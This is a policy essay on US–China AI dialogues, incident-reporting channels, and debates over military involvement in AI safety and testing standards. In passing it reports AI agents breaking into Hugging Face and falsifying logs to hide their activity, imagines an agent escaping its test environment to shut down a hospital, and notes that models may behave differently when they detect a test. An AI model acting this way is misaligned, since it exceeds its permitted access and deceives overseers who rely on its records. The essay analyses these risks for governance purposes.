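Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. They separately agreed to reopen military contacts, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The two countries' top generals spoke by phone that December, and in January 2024 Michael Chase, the Pentagon official responsible for China, hosted a Chinese delegation for defence talks. The two defence establishments were therefore in contact when the AI talks began, but through a different channel.

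The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later joined Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) adds that the Commerce Department sent officials. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign affairs, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House introduced the Chinese list with "including", so it may be incomplete.

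China's co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. He handled relations with the United States rather than AI. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese account, saw very limited consensus and no material outcome. The two governments appear not to have held another dedicated round of AI talks until September 2026.

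### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites this agreement as a precedent in its report on later talks. The agreement affects armed forces more directly than anything that came out of Geneva, yet two politicians announced it. They had the authority to do so because Xi chairs the commission that controls China's armed forces and only the US president can order an American nuclear launch.

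The question was also narrow. Neither president had to give up weapons or let inspectors into a command centre, and neither wanted to hand his own authority to software. That made agreement easy, but it also makes it hard to tell whether either country changed anything as a result.

The agreement could still help an officer who wants to speak publicly. An American general who said in early 2025 that no machine should launch a missile would have been repeating his government's commitment, so policy review should not have been an obstacle. By the end of that year he would have had to be more careful, because the United States had voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

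### How AI became a subject for trade negotiators

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He thought they could have a "wholesome" discussion because the United States was ahead. If the talks depend on that lead, they could become harder to hold as China catches up and both countries have equally dangerous systems to discuss.

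China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the discussion of AI "surprisingly muted" and noted that the American government had issued no similar statement.

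Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, flew to Beijing with Trump, according to The Online Citizen's *Trump meets Xi in Beijing summit heavy on symbolism* (2026), but his presence doesn't show that he discussed AI with anyone. The best-known technology figures on the trip were Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who had business interests in the outcome.

Former American officials argued that summer that talks would let Washington learn about Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument might persuade an intelligence officer who has no interest in cooperation. But it is public, so it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible.

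In July, Reuters' sources expected Bessent to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports that this was the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' existing system for economic and trade consultations.

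Using the trade channel for AI talks is practical because the negotiators already know each other and meet regularly, so nobody has to arrange a new forum or agree on who should chair it. But a trade delegation has little reason to include a weapons tester or a machine-learning researcher, and tariff disputes could disrupt the AI talks. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and the governments extended it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If it collapsed in January, the same officials would be handling both the trade dispute and the AI talks.

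### A warning channel for AI incidents

The US and China agreed at the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Bessent said they might cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These subjects are much closer to AI safety than most of what defence ministries discuss at summits on military AI.

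A hypothetical incident shows what the channel would have to do. On a Friday night, an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The company has to notice and tell the American government, where someone must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. That person needs a counterpart in Beijing who answers at the weekend and can reach whoever is investigating the attack. Meanwhile, Chinese military cyber specialists may have traced the traffic to the United States and concluded that the attack was deliberate.

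VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected expert opinions on several of these steps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. He expected the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes, and thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. An attack like OpenAI's on Hugging Face might therefore qualify under Triolo's standard but not under Chan's.

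Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu message would have to convince Beijing that the incident was a research accident, which is difficult because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Technical evidence would help, but the best evidence might be the agent's own records, which would reveal a lot about an unreleased American model. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

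Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. That news would presumably pass through military personnel, so the armed forces will need to know about the channel even if they take no part in the talks.

The Pentagon may already have more influence on the channel than the list of negotiators suggests. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, is building the American reporting system that Triolo regards as the first requirement. Neither government has said that the system and the channel are connected, but if they are, a Pentagon official will help decide which incidents Bessent's team hears about.

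EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the two countries would also share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those methods would be hard to discuss without researchers, because a finance official can't explain how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

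The next round was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither side appears to have announced a result by early December.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both governments reluctant to cooperate. He still thought the talks were worthwhile because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

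### A military promise from a treasury secretary

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The most far-reaching statement on military AI to come out of the US–China talks came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the remark.

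VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention weapons or armies. The two versions are compatible, but a Chinese officer checking his own government's account for what Xi promised would find only the general version.

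Bessent's wording was also too broad to be taken literally, since ships' guns already fire automatically at incoming missiles. His other statement, that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself, is narrower and more realistic. Centrum.cz pointed out that it leaves open whether a commander may approve a whole operation at the start or must confirm each strike. If approval at the start is enough, an army could let software choose hundreds of targets. A defence official in the discussion would probably have raised this question early.

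Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supported the principle. He told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to people. He also complained that nobody had worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts a war, escalates one or prolongs it.

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disagreements about chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

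Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, also issued a joint statement in Beijing that month supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. China did not endorse the latest REAIM text, so the statement may indicate some interest in returning to that subject.

### Unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. His counterpart was Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

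Each institute in such a dialogue normally chooses its own participants, looking for people who understand the subject, will be taken seriously by the other side, and can get a hearing from their own government afterwards. A retired general easily meets the last two conditions. Allen had commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, so he could explain how a commander decides whether to trust a system, and he could still reach former colleagues. A serving general would have needed approval, and his Chinese hosts would have studied every remark for signs of American policy.

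The first condition is harder for a retired officer to meet. Allen left the Marines in 2013, years before today's chatbots and AI agents existed. Someone in his position can speak with authority about command but has to rely on others to explain what the technology now does. A dialogue on AI therefore needs researchers to take part more than a dialogue on naval incidents does.

Allen and Fu wrote publicly in 2020 about limiting the dangers of military AI, and after years of meetings, the dialogue later produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because English speakers already disagree about what "human control" means, and translation adds room for misunderstanding. Governments also have to agree on definitions, and Triolo expected the official September talks to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

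Unofficial experts had discussed nuclear weapons for years before the presidents reached their agreement on the subject, so the dialogue may have led to it. But the timing alone doesn't prove this, because either president could have reached the same position by asking his own staff.

Chinese military scholars are harder to classify. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, is a fellow at the Tsinghua centre and often writes for foreign readers. He is roughly the Chinese equivalent of the retired American officers, though his fellowship doesn't show that he joined the AI meetings. A scholar at a Chinese military academy, by contrast, would still be in the armed forces and speak with their permission.

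The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical and bring together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Scientists could agree on that text more easily than officials because none of them needed a ministry's approval.

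Officials can also take part in simulation exercises, which would supply the scenarios that Liao found missing. The organisers assign players to roles such as the White House, a Chinese ministry or an AI company, then present a developing crisis and allow a few minutes for each decision. In an exercise based on the Chengdu hospital, the American team might spend the first hour arguing about whether to warn Beijing at all. A colonel can play a reckless president without committing anyone to anything, which she could not do in a speech. But because players know that no real hospital has lost power, an exercise is better at revealing practical problems, such as a missing telephone number, than at predicting what a real president would do.

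### Steve Kelly's talk in Washington

In May 2025 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI held an event in Washington with CNAS and RAND, two think tanks that work regularly with the Pentagon. One speaker was Steve Kelly, a civilian and former FBI and National Security Council official. He had by then moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, which later ran the anonymous survey of officials. FAR.AI published the transcript as Kelly (2025), in *National Security & Defense*.

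Kelly began with familiar military uses of AI, including planning, logistics and aiming weapons. He said the US armed forces were cautious about fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that Pentagon policy ensured "meaningful human control". The policy's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. Kelly accepted more autonomy for missile defence, where the threat is well defined and people react too slowly.

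Kelly's main worry about China was that Xi might come to trust AI more than his own generals. The worry came from what Chinese leaders say about their own officers. Chinese military reformers refer to "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. China's armed forces also have little recent combat experience.

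The argument is plausible but speculative. A leader who doubts his generals may also doubt the software they bought, and Kelly acknowledged that China's public doctrine rejects such reliance. He was also generous to his own side, describing American commanders as capable, experienced and trusted. But he then said that people everywhere risked relying too much on AI and losing the ability to reason for themselves, which would include those commanders.

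Kelly discussed loss of control using a framework from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre argues that nobody should build a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence unless they can guarantee to keep it secure. A missile interceptor passes this test because it is highly autonomous but can do only one thing, while an AI staff officer that could plan any operation and carry it out unsupervised would fail. The test lets a defence audience take loss of control seriously without giving up most of the weapons it already has.

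Kelly also wondered whether large groups of AI agents might behave in ways that no single agent would, as ant colonies do things that one ant cannot. He had seen little analysis of this and thought it worth investigating. About a year later, nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Kelly had not predicted that attack, but he had raised a useful question early with researchers who could work on it.

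Some people he had talked to around the event still doubted that AI models scheme against their developers or that anyone would lose control of them. Such conversations are one reason to meet in person, and they leave almost no record.

### What made attendance possible

It is hard to know which features help these meetings succeed, because nobody can compare the successful ones with a fair sample of failures. Governments announce talks that took place, and institutes publish the results of dialogues that produced some. If a Chinese military academy withdraws its scholars a week before a workshop, the organiser will probably keep quiet about it and try again the next year.

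The Geneva meeting had several of the features that organisers recommend. Governments convened it, it was closed, and the participants had the authority to discuss the subject. It still produced no result that either side could cite. Privacy and official backing may get officials to meet without giving them anything they are willing to agree on.

A narrow question seems to help more. The presidents could agree in one sentence on who decides to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the subject in Geneva, "AI risk and safety", let each delegation talk about whatever it preferred. The incident channel is somewhere in between, because its purpose is clear but the governments must still agree on what counts as an incident.

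Officials probably also find it easier to accept invitations from hosts they know. A defence official who has never heard of FAR.AI will know RAND, which has advised the US Air Force since the 1940s, and can more easily explain its invitation to a superior. Bessent and He have the same advantage in the trade talks, since neither has to justify a meeting that was already scheduled. An AI safety organisation may therefore find it easier to add a session to an established defence conference than to persuade officers to come to a new one.

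With retired go-betweens, an organiser can hold a meeting before any ministry has agreed to take part. The go-betweens can also pass the results to people who did not attend, but their knowledge of the armed forces may be years out of date.

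## Would more military participation make AI safer?

More public participation by the armed forces would probably make AI somewhat safer, because their own use of AI is dangerous and their engineers know a lot about testing hazardous machines. It is much less clear that more private influence would help. When a test engineer tells a parliamentary committee how a model failed, other engineers can learn from it, but if a general privately persuades a company to drop a safeguard, outsiders cannot judge whether he was right. People on both sides of this argument often say "involvement" without specifying whether they mean public participation or private influence.

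### What the armed forces could contribute

The most direct reason to include the armed forces is that they already use AI to help kill people. In *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, Conn (2025) argues that a discussion of AI that excludes military uses leaves out the deadliest uses. She adds that developers can't keep their work out of war by avoiding soldiers, since armies build many of their systems from commercial technology. Developers who want a say in how armies use AI therefore have to talk to military leaders.

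However, talking to military leaders may achieve little. When Anthropic asked to keep two limits on its product, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. But that was a contract negotiation, in which the Pentagon could punish the company. At a public hearing, an officer who rejects a limit has to explain why to lawmakers.

Conn also describes armed forces as some of the most cautious adopters of new technology, because soldiers' lives depend on equipment that works. Much military AI does ordinary jobs such as payroll and navigation, so she thinks military standards could raise civilian ones. One of her examples is Human Readiness Levels, a scale the Pentagon has adopted. Under it, a system can't move to its next stage of development until its developers have properly accounted for the people who will use it, however advanced the technology is.

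She concedes that armies at war may deploy weapons too quickly and without proper testing. That is a large exception, since the United States was at war with Iran in the spring of 2026, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already listed testing among the barriers to AI. The AI Now Institute points to Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to select targets in Gaza, allegedly with no checks on their reliability. Military caution is real, but political leaders can override it, and the public is more likely to notice when they do if test engineers are used to speaking openly.

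Officers also have experience deciding whether to trust a machine's output. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. People who have worked in warning centres can describe what made them doubt an alarm, and developers would need to know this before automating any part of that job.

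Most AI expertise is in industry and universities, and military officers' experience has little to do with neural networks. This is the usual objection to drawing on that experience, and it does mean that officers are poor guides to making a model follow human intentions. They know more about how tired people react to frightening information on a screen.

Armed forces also have money and powers that no charity has. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works against weapons of mass destruction, has long funded scientific research and could fund work on controlling AI. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models, they would need intelligence agencies to detect violations and security specialists to prevent theft of the models.

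However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a university laboratory that takes defence money may come under classification rules that limit what it can publish and whom it can work with abroad. The funding and enforcement could also go ahead without any officer speaking publicly, so they are arguments for military involvement but not for public participation.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

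Some critics think the AI safety debate neglects the harm that armed forces could do with today's AI. In The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that politicians and the technology industry were asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but few people were asking whether the Pentagon would. His main example was an incident that CNN had reported ten days earlier.

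CNN's original report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an intelligence report from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises how CNN's sources said it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

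The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and discovered the mistake.

Biddle's summary of these events matches CNN's, but his headline overstates the evidence. One of CNN's four unnamed sources said that the report "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little information is public to tell whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, and CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst used. Biddle also writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding to start a war, the war to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone.

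Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their articles don't confirm it. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a Pentagon official who neither confirmed nor denied the incident, saying that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The fairest conclusion is that the near-boarding probably happened, since four people described it to experienced reporters, but that the claim that it almost started a war is one person's opinion.

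Biddle's claim that no one seemed to care is also too strong, because newspapers from Israel to Argentina covered the story. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar complaint in The Guardian. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they argued that policymakers focus on hypothetical superintelligence and overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. This is a fair criticism of the AI safety summits, which left military AI off their agendas.

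The people who worry about superintelligence could still be right. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July with no military involvement. Legislators could hold separate hearings on runaway agents and on chatbots in intelligence work, but their time is limited and the more dramatic subject may get most of it.

The ship incident was a case of the over-reliance on AI that Kelly had warned about a year earlier, not of an AI escaping human control. A person asked the question, a person circulated the answer and other people planned the operation. In the Pentagon's defense, the human check did work, but very late. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN there was no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

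An officer who explained the mistake in public could help analysts in other countries avoid it. Officials treated this report as ordinary intelligence, so one obvious lesson is to label reports that AI has helped write. The public knows about the incident only from anonymous sources, whom no committee can question.

### What could go wrong

#### A faster arms race

A general who warns that AI might kill everyone also tells rivals that AI is extremely powerful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how uncertainty can feed an arms race in AI weapons. Policymakers who don't know how much AI will matter in battle may overestimate it, because investing too little seems worse than investing too much. Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces may not want to remove people from decisions but that competition pushes them to. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, worried that rivals might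 use "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

However, the AI race began without warnings from generals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race to China to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used the race as an argument against regulation. An officer who publicly doubted that racing was wise would add a view the debate lacks.

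Such an officer is also the least likely to get permission to speak. Under the present American rules, more participation could mostly mean more officials saying that the country has to win, as Troy Meink and Cameron Stanley already do. An organiser who judged progress by the number of military speakers on conference panels would count this as an improvement, even though it would mainly strengthen the case for speed.

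#### More secrecy

Military interest could make AI research less open. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, which tempts governments to restrict publications and researchers' travel. On testing, the AI Now Institute says that outsiders can't check the models or their military uses, because companies keep the models secret and armed forces classify how they use them. As security officials gained influence over American model testing in 2026, fewer results were published.

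Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. The objection is to moving AI safety work into defence agencies, however, and an official who describes a test in public makes the field more open, even if she has to leave out the details.

#### Believing in the power and ignoring the danger

Governments that become convinced that a technology is important often develop it for military use. An official who hears that a future AI could outthink every general may ask for a larger budget and overlook the warning about control. Even Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who signed both open letters, wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

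Avoiding the Pentagon's attention used to be a better reason for researchers to keep quiet about AI. By 2026 the president was telling officials to write "super intelligence" in government documents, so researchers can't keep the Pentagon from noticing that AI is powerful. They can still affect whether Pentagon officials hear about the dangers from people who understand them.

One way to get the attention of officials in Washington is to describe control of AI as part of the race, with an uncontrolled system as another enemy to beat. This may persuade them, but it keeps the pressure to finish first, which makes developers skip tests.

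#### Giving rivals something to threaten

If powerful Americans visibly fear an AI disaster, a rival could use that fear to bargain. China might hint, for example, that its laboratories would stop safety testing unless Washington relaxed its chip export controls. The threat is weaker than it looks because an uncontrolled Chinese system would endanger China first.

The American government has also discussed such dangers openly before, with an enemy listening. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a public speech about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. It is hard to show that the speech changed Soviet practice, but the speech gave the Soviet Union no obvious way to extract concessions.

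#### AI that obeys the wrong people

An AI system that always obeyed its commanders would solve the problem of control but could still be dangerous to everyone else. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, called harm to democracy one of the most important risks of AI and said it gets too little attention. More military involvement makes this risk worse if it happens through secret contracts. Public testimony reduces the risk, because legislators need to know about a use of AI before they can limit it.

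### Have AI companies weakened the meaning of safety?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with vaguer terms, and that this has made it easier for armed forces to adopt systems that older standards would have rejected. They call this "safety revisionism".

They start from the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and let the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Once a limit exists, engineers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system meets the limit in a particular setting.

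Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies use the same words to mean something else. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, a safety case helps set a target, although its purpose is to show that a system meets a target already set. Other proposals contain promises that a model won't autonomously undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but they don't define these terms or give a tolerable probability. "Red-teaming" in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs.

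The older approach can be much more exact. Engineers give a protective device, such as an emergency shutdown system, a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) that limits how often it may fail when needed. The last column below shows roughly how many tests in a row the device must pass for engineers to be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

| Level | Failure rate must be below | Tests passed in a row |
|---|---|---|
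| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

If a device fails with probability *p* each time, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers want any device that is worse than the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, which requires about 3/*p* tests, where *p* is now the limit.

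#### Do the older methods fit general-purpose models?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that current certification procedures were designed for conventional systems and give little guidance on how to measure AI. The calculation shows part of the problem, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the device stays the same. AI models often do badly in conditions unlike their training, and some behave differently when they detect a test. Companies also release new versions every few months, so 3,000 clean results for the old model prove little about its replacement.

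Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that these problems are a reason to keep such models out of dangerous jobs, and that nobody should try to certify a model in general. An engineer can ask whether a chatbot is safe for a specific task, such as reading cargo manifests, but can't say whether it is safe in general. Suppose it wrongly reports weapons parts in one of every 1,000 manifests, and analysts give it 200 a day. It would raise a false alarm about every five days. That may be acceptable if a person checks the original documents before anyone acts, but not if aircraft take off because of the chatbot's answer.

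This is a good answer for a system with a defined job, which includes most military software. It doesn't work when a thief steals a model and chooses his own use for it, or when agents leave their assigned task and break into another company. In those cases evaluators have to find out what the model can do, which is the kind of "capability evaluation" that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, though they accept that it can be useful when engineers apply systematic safety thinking. Armed forces need both kinds of test, because a model that can't help anyone make a pathogen may still be very bad at telling a tank from a tractor.

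#### Did the new vocabulary speed up military adoption?

The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The task force chose capability evaluations over traditional safety methods, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had warned that commercial models had security vulnerabilities and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

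This shows that the Pentagon adopted the AI industry's way of testing while at least one of its senior officials was wary. Fear of China and pressure for speed could explain the faster adoption, so we can't conclude that vague definitions caused it. Hegseth, for example, called testing a barrier without relying on a new definition of a safety case.

A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and praised reliable power plants, which are reliable partly because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that politicians can dismiss safety this way because AI researchers have separated the word "safety" from its practical meaning.

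Their argument also suggests that test engineers would be the most useful military participants in public discussions, because they know the older methods and can say when a company's safety claim would fail an ordinary military review. But the armed forces shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought that military organisations, like autocratic governments, put too much weight on preserving the institution and too little on harm to individuals. On his view, engineers from the Pentagon and from AI companies should give evidence, and elected representatives should set the limit on risk.

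The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, has gone further, saying there is a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until there is enough evidence that it is safe. Much of the evidence for lifting a moratorium would have to come from military testers, so they would still need to take part.

### Project Maven and the engineers' mistrust

Some AI engineers don't want to work with armed forces at all. The best-known example is the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. When Google's part in it became public, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google replied that its software was for non-offensive uses, but the employees feared that it would help choose targets. Several resigned. In June 2018 Google announced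 that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

Surveys from this period suggest that not everyone in the field shared the protesters' views. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States and found that roughly three quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects.

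*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. The researchers also had little trust in armed forces. The two results are compatible, because someone may be happy to improve a supply chain for the Pentagon but refuse to help it aim a missile. Both surveys relied on people who chose to answer. Both also took place before the invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of past opinion than of present opinion.

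The companies have since changed their position. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That July it received a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists later deals with SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Project Maven continued after Google left, and American forces used it in the war with Iran. That supports Conn's point that staying away doesn't stop the military from using AI. The protesters could reply that they kept one of the world's strongest AI companies out of weapons work for nearly seven years.

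Employees seem to have changed less than their employers. Some at OpenAI and Google signed the letter supporting Anthropic's limits. An OpenAI researcher writes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that AI companies should put clearly beneficial uses, such as science and healthcare, ahead of military and surveillance work, and would rather leave that work to a competitor. One post and one letter can't show how common that opinion is.

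The treatment of Anthropic has given engineers new reasons for mistrust. MINT Research (2026) notes that the government's whole rationale for blacklisting the company was a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote after two of the three actions in dispute. The Pentagon's promise to use AI only lawfully may not reassure engineers much, since, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, there are essentially no federal laws on military AI. An officer might reassure them more by describing in public how her service tests a model and who is allowed to switch it off.
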